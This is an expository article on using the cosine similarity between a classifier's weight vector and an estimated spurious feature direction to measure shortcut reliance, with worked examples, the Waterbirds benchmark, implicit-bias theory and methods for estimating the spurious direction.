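# Cosine similarity between learned weights and a spurious feature direction as a measure of shortcut reliance

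## Shortcuts, linear classifiers and directions in feature space

Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between a trained classifier's weight vector and a direction that represents some property of its inputs. Researchers compute it when they suspect that a classifier relies on a property that merely accompanied the right answer in the training data, such as the background of a photograph or the model of a hospital scanner. A large cosine suggests that the classifier uses the property, and one near zero suggests that it doesn't.

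A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually build one from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Rather than write the classification rule by hand, they adjust the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Any rule that gives the right answers on those examples meets this requirement, even if it is based on a different property from the one the labelers had in mind.

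### Shortcuts and groups

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when position was no longer tied to shape, because it had learned a rule about location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separate the training images, so testing on more images of the same kind cannot show which one a network uses. The paper also describes cases from practice. Some classifiers miss a cow on a beach because the cows in their training photographs stood on grass, and one pneumonia detector identified the hospital from a metal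 token in the X-ray.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution because of a correlation that fails under other conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions in current use, based on failure under a changed distribution, a non-causal link to the label, and fragility under adversarial changes to the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) adds that the literature treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms. Two other terms describe input properties that a decision rule might use. A *spurious attribute* is correlated with the label in training but does not define it. A *core feature* indicates the label in every setting where people intend to use the model.

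The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of lakes, oceans or forests. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The bird supplies the core features, and the background is the spurious attribute.

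Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report the four sizes, and the 95-to-5 split settles which size belongs to which group:

| Group | Training images | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | majority |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | majority |
| Landbird on water | 184 | minority |
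| Waterbird on land | 56 | minority |

The attribute agrees with the label in the *majority groups* and disagrees with it in the *minority groups*. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. Average accuracy can be high despite such errors, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the four groups. The conventionally trained network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate in that group would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

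The same analysis applies outside image classification. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language-model agent trained on factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and mathematics questions, which called for a Python interpreter. In training, the factual questions came with a particular pair of tags. When the researchers later added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent ran a web search.

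### Feature vectors and linear heads

A typical image classifier has two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns the pixels into a list of d numbers called the feature vector, z. In a convolutional network, the last stage of the extractor produces d small grids, each recording how strongly a particular pattern is present at each place in the image, and then averages each grid to a single number. In ResNet-50, a common choice, d is 2,048.

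The second part is the *classification head*, a single linear layer. It holds one weight vector w and one constant b for each class, and its score for a class is the dot product of weights and features plus the constant:

score = w · z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, so the two weight vectors can be replaced by their difference, w, which gives positive scores for one class and negative scores for the other.

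We can think of z as a point in d-dimensional space and w as an arrow in the same space. The score rises fastest when the point moves in the direction of the arrow and stays the same when the point moves at right angles to it.

A background rarely has its own coordinate in this space. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a network on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of an object, and made the digit correlate with the object's class. Many of the grids responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and the averaging step then merged the two responses into one number. Representing a spurious attribute therefore requires a combination of coordinates, called a *spurious direction* u. Some researchers estimate u from differences between the mean feature vectors of groups, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) do in *Spurious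 Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Others use the weights of a second classifier that predicts the attribute.

### Cosine similarity and a two-feature example

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(w, u) = (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖), where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends on the angle between them, not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

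A classifier with only two features is enough to show the measure at work, and small enough to check by hand. The set-up follows a simulation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, who used a hundred features of each kind instead of one. The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The spurious attribute a is +1 for water and −1 for land. The two features are

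x_core = y + noise

x_spu = a + noise

where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The majority groups are those with a = y and the minority groups those with a = −y. The classifier has weights w = (2, 1) and no constant, so its score is 2x_core + x_spu, and it predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. These weights are an arbitrary choice, not the result of training.

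The spurious direction is the second axis, u = (0, 1). The dot product of w and u is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, the length of w is √(4 + 1) = √5, and the length of u is 1. The weight alignment is therefore 1/√5, or about 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The cosine with the core axis (1, 0) is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The average score is 3 for waterbirds on water and 1 for waterbirds on land, compared with −3 for landbirds on land and −1 for landbirds on water. The minority groups are therefore closer to the decision boundary at zero, and the noise determines how many of their members are misclassified.

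### Correlated, encoded and used

The complaint that a classifier "has picked up" the background can mean that the background is correlated with the label in the data, that the features encode the background, or that the classifier uses it. The first two can be true even if the classifier doesn't use the background.

Correlation is a property of the dataset and exists before anyone trains a model. If the two classes in the two-feature example are equally common and a agrees with y in 95% of cases, the correlation between a and y is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The correlation can also disappear while the model stays the same. In the Waterbirds test images, for example, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background, so background and class are uncorrelated.

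Encoding is a property of the feature vectors. Researchers usually test for it with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted to a finished model's features to predict the attribute. In the two-feature example, a probe can predict the attribute from the sign of x_spu alone. High accuracy means that the features carry the attribute. Low accuracy is ambiguous because the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

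Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, say that a classifier uses a property if intervening to change that property changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The size of the change, with all else fixed, is the classifier's *reliance* on the property. For example, a waterbird on land with features (0.4, −1.2) has a score of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the classifier calls it a landbird. Replacing the land with water while keeping the noise the same raises the second feature by 2 to 0.8 and the score to 1.6, so the classifier now calls it a waterbird. Chew and Wang did much the same with their composite images, exchanging either the digit or the object for one from another image and recording how far the output moved. The object accounted on average for 69.9% of the sum of the two effects in an ordinarily trained network, and for 95.6% in a network whose training data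 had no link between digit and class.

A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so it shows only whether the features encode the attribute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the model, extract its features and fit the probe to them without using the model's original task again. If the weights in the two-feature example were (2, 0) instead of (2, 1), the classifier would ignore the background, but the best probe for the background would be just as accurate. Su and Zhang prove the general point with a simpler example, in which the features are (M, Z), M and Z are independent, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, although changing M never changes a prediction.

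Trained networks, too, can evidently encode a property that their training gave them no reason to keep. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probe accuracy for the same architecture fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when its word vectors started from random values. These results do not prove that the encoder's answers would stay the same if the tense changed.

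*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) directly tests whether vision transformers that count objects use the information that probes can read from them. These networks divide an image into patches and carry a vector, or token, for each. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but overwriting those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, overwriting them flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much a network uses the information.

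Core features can go unused in the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network's features were good enough to classify the birds, but the background still affected its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute much of this to the classification head, which can give spurious features too much weight, and found that retraining only this layer on balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

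If the fault lies in the head, one can look for it in the head's weights, and this is the idea behind weight alignment as a test of use. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes the comparison for medical images on just these grounds: scanner information in the features is a prerequisite for a shortcut but no proof that the classifier uses it. The link between cosine and use is a short calculation. Move a feature vector a distance t along a spurious direction of length 1, and the score changes by

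t (w · u) = t ‖w‖ cos(w, u)

so a cosine of zero means that the move has no effect on the score. In the two-feature example a change of background moves the features by 2 along u, and the score changes by 2 × √5 × 1/√5 = 2, as it did for the waterbird above. The match is exact because u is, by construction, the path that the features take when the background changes. In a trained network somebody has to estimate that path, and the cosine is evidence about use only so far as the estimate is right.

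## Why the length of the weight vector is divided out

The dot product w · u, called the raw projection when u has length 1, gives the change in score for each unit moved along the spurious direction. It seems simpler than the cosine, but it depends on the length of w. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the raw projection ten times larger, even though w still points in the same direction.

In the two-feature example, the weights (2, 1) and (20, 10) have raw projections of 1 and 10 on the spurious axis, but both have a cosine of 0.45. The second classifier's score for any input is ten times the first's and has the same sign, so the two classifiers agree on every input. If the classifier has a constant b, it must also be multiplied by ten, or the decision boundary moves. For the earlier waterbird on land, changing the background moves the score from −0.4 to 1.6 with the first classifier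 and from −4 to 16 with the second, so both predictions flip.

The same holds for any number of classes, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this is the only linear transformation of the scores that never changes a predicted class.

The length of the weight vector depends mostly on how long training ran and with what settings, so the measure divides it out. This would be a mistake if a longer weight vector were a sign of shortcut reliance.

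### Growth in length and convergence in direction

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the logistic loss or its multiclass version, the cross-entropy loss. For one example, let the margin m be the score multiplied by the label, so that m is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. So once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss, as a theorem in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) shows.

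Removing the noise from the two-feature example, so that x_core = y and x_spu = a, shows how large the effect is. Only four distinct points remain, and 95% of the examples are in the majority groups. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this dataset as its simplest test case. The weights (2, 1) classify all four points correctly, with margins of 3 for majority examples and 1 for minority examples, and an average loss of 0.062. The weights (20, 10) also classify all four points correctly, but with margins of 30 and 10, and an average loss of about 0.000002.

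Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this process leads. They assume the training data are linearly separable, meaning some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. They also assume plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

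They first show that the weights never converge. Each training example pushes the weights toward its own feature vector, or away from it if the label is negative. Every push has a positive component along any vector that separates the data, so the pushes cannot cancel. Gradient descent nevertheless drives their sum toward zero, which is possible only if each push shrinks to zero. This requires every example's margin to grow without limit, so the length of the weight vector must also grow without limit.

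The direction of the weight vector depends on which examples keep pushing on it longest. At a large margin m, the push has a size of about e^(−m), so examples with small margins dominate. By this formula, a minority example in the four-point dataset pushes e² ≈ 7 times as hard as a majority example when the weights are (2, 1), and e²⁰ ≈ 485 million times as hard when they are (20, 10). Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, matter, and the weight vector approaches a sum of them with non-negative coefficients. That property characterizes the maximum-margin solution ŵ, the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

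The speed follows from the same formula. If the weights are g times ŵ, the support vectors have margin g and push with a size proportional to e^(−g). A quantity that grows at the rate e^(−g) grows like the logarithm of time, which gives the theorem:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of steps, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. Its share of w(t) therefore shrinks to zero, and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. This convergence is very slow, because the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

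In the four-point dataset the maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), because the core weight must exceed the spurious weight by at least 1 in both directions. The cosine with the spurious axis should therefore fall to zero. If we replace the logistic loss by e^(−m), start from zero weights and make the steps infinitely small, the path has an exact solution. With p = 0.95 as the majority share,

w_core + w_spu = log(1 + 2pt) and w_core − w_spu = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

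| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Length | Cosine | Background strength that flips a minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 4.08 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 8.51 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 13.07 | 0.11 | 8.8 |

The last column is the core weight divided by the spurious weight. The background feature would have to be stronger than in training by this factor before the classifier got a minority example wrong. The factor rises throughout, so the decisions become less sensitive to the background. The cosine correctly falls over the same period, but the raw projection, which is the spurious weight itself, triples.

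Nagarajan and colleagues plotted this cosine for their own runs because they held that the spurious weight alone "does not make sense" when the length grows without bound. The cosine seemed to stall at a higher level for stronger spurious correlations, even though its eventual limit was zero. They proved that the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution shrinks as 1/log t, multiplied by a factor that increases with p. Dividing out the length therefore does not remove the effect of training time, and a classifier stopped early can have a larger cosine than the same classifier stopped late.

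The limit is also not always zero. With realistic features, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs longer weights to fit many examples than to fit a few. It can therefore have shorter weights if it separates the majority groups by background and uses the core features only for the minority. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest one available, so it gives the background some weight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows for linear networks that a preference for shortcuts can survive even when training restrains the margin, so margin maximization cannot be the only cause of that preference.

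*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the theorem to large constant step sizes. But Soudry and colleagues show a simple dataset on which Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, ends up with a different direction. For a deep network, the theorem covers the classification head only if the features stop changing and separate the training examples.

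### Training time, weight decay and temperature

Trained networks show the predicted growth. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and tracked the length of its last layer. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length rose from 20.3 to 27.5, while the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. If the direction had stayed fixed, every raw projection would have risen by about 36%, with almost no change in the predictions. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, examined the weight updates in small networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. After these networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates mostly scaled up the scores, usually by stretching the weights along their current direction.

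Weight decay stops the growth by shrinking all weights by a small fraction at each step. With AdamW, the standard optimizer that combines Adam with weight decay, the length settles where the shrinking balances the growth. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, give this length as approximately

‖W‖ ≈ √(K C η / λ)

for a layer with C inputs and K outputs, learning rate η and weight decay λ. Consider a head with 2,048 features, two classes and a learning rate of 0.001. The formula gives a length of 6.4 for a weight decay of 0.1 and 64 for a weight decay of 0.001, if training runs long enough to reach the balance. This is the same tenfold difference as between (2, 1) and (20, 10), and it comes from a setting that has nothing to do with backgrounds. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives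 a similar equilibrium for AdamW and for newer optimizers.

Weight vectors also differ in length between the classes of a single head. Common classes receive more updates than rare ones and usually end up with longer weight vectors, as *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026) explains. Comparing raw projections across classes would therefore make common classes look more dependent on any attribute.

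After training, engineers often rescale the classifier's scores to make its probabilities more accurate. In temperature scaling, they multiply all scores by one positive number, the inverse temperature, which they fit on held-out examples. An inverse temperature of 0.1 turns the weights (20, 10) into (2, 1), which reduces the raw projection by a factor of ten without changing any predicted class.

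Some of these settings also affect the direction, and dividing by the length cannot correct for that. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping gradient descent early with adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights. It proves that, for matched settings, the two solutions differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This is a weak guarantee for the cosine. If one solution is at 63 degrees to the spurious direction, the other could be anywhere between 18 and 108 degrees, with a cosine between 0.95 and −0.32. On separable data, the angle between the two solutions eventually shrinks to zero.

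In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) trained linear classifiers on synthetic data with a penalty on large scores. Label smoothing is a penalty of this type. Varying the penalty's strength changed the length of the weights a great deal but barely changed their cosine with the true feature axis. Introducing the penalty, however, abruptly moved the weights' direction from the maximum-margin solution toward Fisher's linear discriminant, which takes the spread of the data into account. Cosines from heads trained with and without label smoothing may therefore differ for this reason alone.

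### Five candidate measures

Researchers have used several measures of how much weight lies along a spurious direction. The table compares five of them on four classifiers. In the classifier with weights (2, −1), water lowers the score for "waterbird". The classifier with weights (2, 1, 10) has a third feature that is zero for every input.

| Measure | (2, 1) | (20, 10) | (2, −1) | (2, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
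| Raw projection | 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Signed cosine | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Absolute cosine | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Squared cosine | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Spurious weight ÷ core weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw projection keeps both the sign and the scale. It suits theoretical work that follows one model through training. For example, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) splits each neuron's weight vector into perpendicular parts and tracks the part on the spurious axis. The raw projection is a poor basis for comparing separately trained models.

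The signed cosine discards only the scale. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* uses it, with one value for each pair of a diagnostic class and a scanner or other metadata class. The sign determines which groups are at risk. With weights (2, −1), the average score is 3 for waterbirds on land and only 1 for waterbirds on water, so the majority groups are now the ones near the boundary. The absolute cosine is the same for these weights as for (2, 1), so it makes sense mainly when the spurious direction has no natural orientation and a sign would be arbitrary.

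The squared cosine is the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies along a given direction. For (2, 1), the shares are 1/5 for the background and 4/5 for the bird. The shares add up to 1 over any full set of perpendicular axes, but not if the core and spurious directions overlap. Squaring also makes weak alignments look negligible, since a cosine of 0.10 becomes 0.01. *BiasFlow* (2026) uses a squared cosine as a training penalty, but that cosine compares two differences between group means and does not involve the head's weights. According to the paper, this penalty may also suppress useful features, because the estimated spurious direction can contain some of the difference between the classes.

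The ratio of spurious to core weight is the only one of the five that gives the same value for all three classifiers with identical predictions. With two features, it carries the same information as the cosine, since a ratio r corresponds to a cosine of r/√(1 + r²). In larger feature spaces, the ratio is the better measure if a trustworthy core direction is available, which is not the case for most trained networks. The ratio is also unstable when the core weight is small. Core and spurious weights of (0.01, 1) and (0.001, 1) give ratios of 100 and 1,000, although both have a cosine of almost exactly 1. The signed cosine is usually the practical choice because it needs only the spurious direction.

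### The costs of dividing by the length

A classifier's confidence depends on the length of its weight vector. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts a score into a probability. For the waterbird on land, the score of −0.4 gives a 40% probability of "waterbird", and changing the background to water raises it to 83%. With weights ten times as long, the same change raises the probability from 2% to almost 100%. Both classifiers have a cosine of 0.45, and they rely on the background equally if reliance means a change in the predicted class. But the second relies on it more than twice as much for this bird if reliance means a change in the predicted probability.

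The length matters when people act on a classifier's probabilities, for example when a doctor reviews only the uncertain scans. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of its 80% predictions are right. Wu and colleagues prove that, with noisy labels and more features than training examples, gradient descent run to convergence gives a poorly calibrated classifier, while stopping at a suitable time gives a well-calibrated one. From epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, the CIFAR-10 network's validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because it made its remaining mistakes with higher confidence. The same can happen with minority examples that a classifier gets wrong because of a shortcut, so the length is worth reporting next to the cosine.

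The cosine also falls when weight grows in any other direction, useful or not. In the last column of the table, the third feature is zero for every input, so its weight of 10 never affects a score. But the length rises from √5 to √105, and the cosine drops from 0.45 to about 0.10. Someone who saw only the 0.10 might conclude that the classifier hardly used the background, although its predictions haven't changed. A feature fixed at a nonzero value would have the same effect if the constant b cancelled its contribution.

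Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) state in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that any weight vector splits into a part within the directions in which the data vary and a part perpendicular to them, and that the perpendicular part changes no margin. The shortest separating vector has no perpendicular part. A trained head can keep one from its random starting weights, because each gradient step is a combination of training feature vectors and leaves that part unchanged. Weight decay removes it gradually, and a researcher can remove it at once by projecting the weights onto the principal components of the features.

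Projection does not help with noise features, which vary but carry no information about the label. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples with one core feature, one spurious feature and up to about 2,000 noise features. The spurious feature had a larger scale than the core feature, which also affects the cosine unless the features are whitened. The ordinary classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the minority examples through accidental patterns in the noise. The weights on noise features lengthen the vector and lower its cosine with the spurious direction, but the classifier still relies on the shortcut on new data, where the accidental patterns are absent. A low cosine is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut when a head has more features than training examples.

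## Choosing the weight vector and estimating the spurious direction

Researchers have to construct both vectors that the cosine compares. A trained network's classification head has one weight vector for each class instead of a single w, and nothing in it marks the spurious direction. How researchers choose the two vectors can change the result. For example, a classifier that ignores the background completely can have a weight alignment of 0 with one estimate of the spurious direction and 1 with another.

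### The difference between two class vectors

The head converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

where s_k is the score for class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose someone adds the same vector v to the weights of every class. Every score then rises by v · z, so the numerator and every term of the denominator grow by the same factor, e^(v · z), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every possible input, but the class vectors now point in other directions.

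In the two-feature example, the waterbird vector is (1, 0.5) and the landbird vector is (−1, −0.5), so their difference is (2, 1). The table gives the cosines of these vectors with the background axis (0, 1) for three choices of v.

| Vector added to both | Waterbird weights | Landbird weights | Waterbird cosine | Landbird cosine | Cosine of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
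| (0, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2.5) | (−1, 1.5) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

All three rows describe the same classifier, because subtracting one class vector from the other removes v and leaves the same difference in each row. Looking at the class vectors separately could make it seem that the waterbird score ignores the background (middle row) or that water counts in favor of both classes (last row).

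With more than two classes, one can take the difference between the weight vectors for each pair of classes, or subtract the average class vector from each one. A pairwise difference is easier to interpret because the cosine for "cow minus camel" concerns the choice between those two animals, whereas a centered cow vector compares cows with the average of all the classes.

The shared component is often left over from the random starting weights, like the part of a weight vector perpendicular to the data. Plain gradient descent does not remove it, because the cross-entropy gradients for the class vectors sum to zero for every training example. A probe with one weight vector for each value of an attribute can also have a shared component that does not affect its predictions. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* compares each diagnostic class vector with each scanner vector separately, so a shared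 component in either head can affect the cosines.

### The model's own head or a refitted one

The weight vector should come from the head that makes the predictions. Researchers sometimes fit a new linear head for the same task to the trained network's features, perhaps because the original head is unavailable or has an awkward form. The new head's direction depends on the data, regularization and training time used to fit it, so its cosine shows what a classifier fitted that way would use, which may differ from what the original head uses. The two heads can also perform very differently. On one network trained to protect its worst group, *BiasFlow* reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% for the original head and 40.7% for a new head fitted to the same features on biased data.

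SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images, has an unusual, fixed weight vector. Its last step averages a 14 × 18 grid of numbers, so the vector is 252 ones, up to scale, and training can only adapt the features to it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* includes both this vector and a head newly fitted to predict premature birth. The cosine for the vector of ones describes SA-SonoNet itself, while the cosine for the fitted head describes what else a linear classifier could do with the same 252 numbers.

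### Known coordinates and differences of means

In synthetic data such as the two-feature example, the spurious direction is a known coordinate, so it needs no estimation. Using a single coordinate as the direction fails if the attribute also affects other coordinates, as it usually does in a trained network.

The simplest estimate from real data is the difference of the pooled attribute means, which is the average feature vector of all images with water minus that of all images with land. This requires only attribute labels, but the two averages are taken over different mixtures of classes.

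Suppose that the features encode only the class. Waterbirds have the mean feature vector m₊ and landbirds m₋, whatever is behind them. The two classes are equally common, and the background agrees with the label in 90% of the images. Then

mean(water) = 0.9 m₊ + 0.1 m₋

mean(land) = 0.1 m₊ + 0.9 m₋

mean(water) − mean(land) = 0.8 (m₊ − m₋)

The features do not encode the background at all, but the pooled attribute difference is 0.8 times the class difference, so the cosine between them is 1. A classifier whose weights point along the class difference would have a weight alignment of 1 with this "spurious direction". Dividing by the length adds to the problem because it discards the size of the pooled difference. With an agreement rate p, the pooled difference is 2p − 1 times the class difference. At 51% agreement, it is only 0.02 times the class difference, yet the cosine is still 1 apart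 from sampling noise.

*BiasFlow* states the general rule that the mean for one attribute value is the average of the group means, weighted by each class's share of the images with that value. With two classes, the paper's alignment index is the squared cosine between the class difference and the pooled attribute difference. If training removes the attribute's effect within each class, the pooled attribute difference reflects only the difference in class mixture, and the index may rise toward 1.

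Comparing images of the same class avoids this problem. For each class, one subtracts the mean for land from the mean for water, then averages these differences over the classes. Park and colleagues define their spurious direction this way, and their core direction as the average difference between classes on the same background. If the features encode only the class, both within-class differences are zero, apart from sampling noise. The length of the estimate is therefore worth checking before normalizing, which would scale even pure noise to unit length. Park and colleagues' printed definition puts absolute-value bars around each difference. A cosine needs the signs, because taking absolute values coordinate by coordinate would turn (1, −1) into (1, 1), which is at right angles to it.

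Within-class estimation requires both labels and some images in every group, so it is impossible if the attribute and the class agree perfectly. It is also noisy if a group is small. Take the Waterbirds group sizes and assume 2,048 uncorrelated features with unit variance within each group. The squared length of the error in the averaged difference is then about

(2,048 / 4) × (1/56 + 1/1,057 + 1/184 + 1/3,498) ≈ 12.6

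which is a length of 3.5. The 56 waterbirds on land account for almost three quarters of the squared error. If the true shift has a length of 5, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.82 with it. If the true shift has a length of 2, that cosine is only 0.49. Noise of this kind usually pulls the weight alignment toward zero, which makes a shortcut look weaker than it is. Real features are correlated, so the size of the error will differ.

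Balancing the data so that every group has the same weight gives the same estimate, because the pooled difference then equals the average of the within-class differences. Neither method removes differences between subtypes within a class. If most waterbirds photographed on water were gulls and most photographed on land were ducks, the within-class difference would include the difference between gulls and ducks.

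The spurious direction can also be estimated from pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a version of Waterbirds in which class and background agreed for all 2,066 training birds, so the training set had no minority groups. They took 64 other birds, each shown once on water and once on land, and estimated the background direction by averaging the 64 differences between feature vectors. The bird cancels out of every difference, so the method requires no class labels. Comparing the individual differences also shows whether changing the background shifts all the feature vectors in roughly the same direction, which is an assumption behind using a single vector u.

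Making pairs requires a way to edit the input. Pasting a bird onto a new background is easy, but it is hard to turn an ultrasound image from one scanner into the image that another scanner would have produced. The editing must also leave no artifacts, or the estimated direction will reflect them.

An estimate of the spurious direction applies to one network at one point in training. When Fel and colleagues trained a whole network with a penalty for using one fixed background direction, the network came to represent the background along a different direction. They therefore recomputed the direction every 100 training steps in their main experiments. If two networks have different cosines, the difference may come from their spurious directions as well as their weights.

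### Probe weights on correlated data

A researcher can also fit a linear probe that predicts the attribute and use its weight vector as u. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* obtains its scanner vectors this way. Like the pooled difference, this method needs only attribute labels, and it has the same problem when the class and attribute are correlated, because the class then helps predict the attribute. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for grassland that could use a cow's horns.

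A probe may use the class features even when the attribute's own features already predict the attribute perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a maximum-margin probe, which long training with the logistic loss also approaches on separable data. A probe that uses only the attribute's features has some examples closest to its boundary. If the class features can also separate those examples by attribute, putting a little weight on the class features moves all of them further from the boundary. The other examples are already further away, and a small enough weight keeps them outside the old margin. The smallest margin therefore grows, so the maximum-margin probe must use the class features.

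This can happen with just four points, where the first coordinate encodes the bird and the second the background. The majority examples are a waterbird on water at (1, 1) and a landbird on land at (−1, −1). The minority examples have more vivid backgrounds, with a landbird on water at (−1, 3) and a waterbird on land at (1, −3). The probe (0, 1) predicts the background perfectly, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from the nearest points. The probe (1, 1) is also perfect, but its boundary is 1.41 from all four points, so it has the maximum margin. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the bird, yet its cosine similarity with the maximum-margin probe is 0.71.

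Experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that trained language models have the same problem. They started with classifiers that did not use a given attribute, repeatedly fitted probes for the attribute, and projected the probes' directions out of the features. If those directions had encoded only the attribute, removing them would not have harmed the classifiers. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the attribute. Accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation between attribute and label that they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

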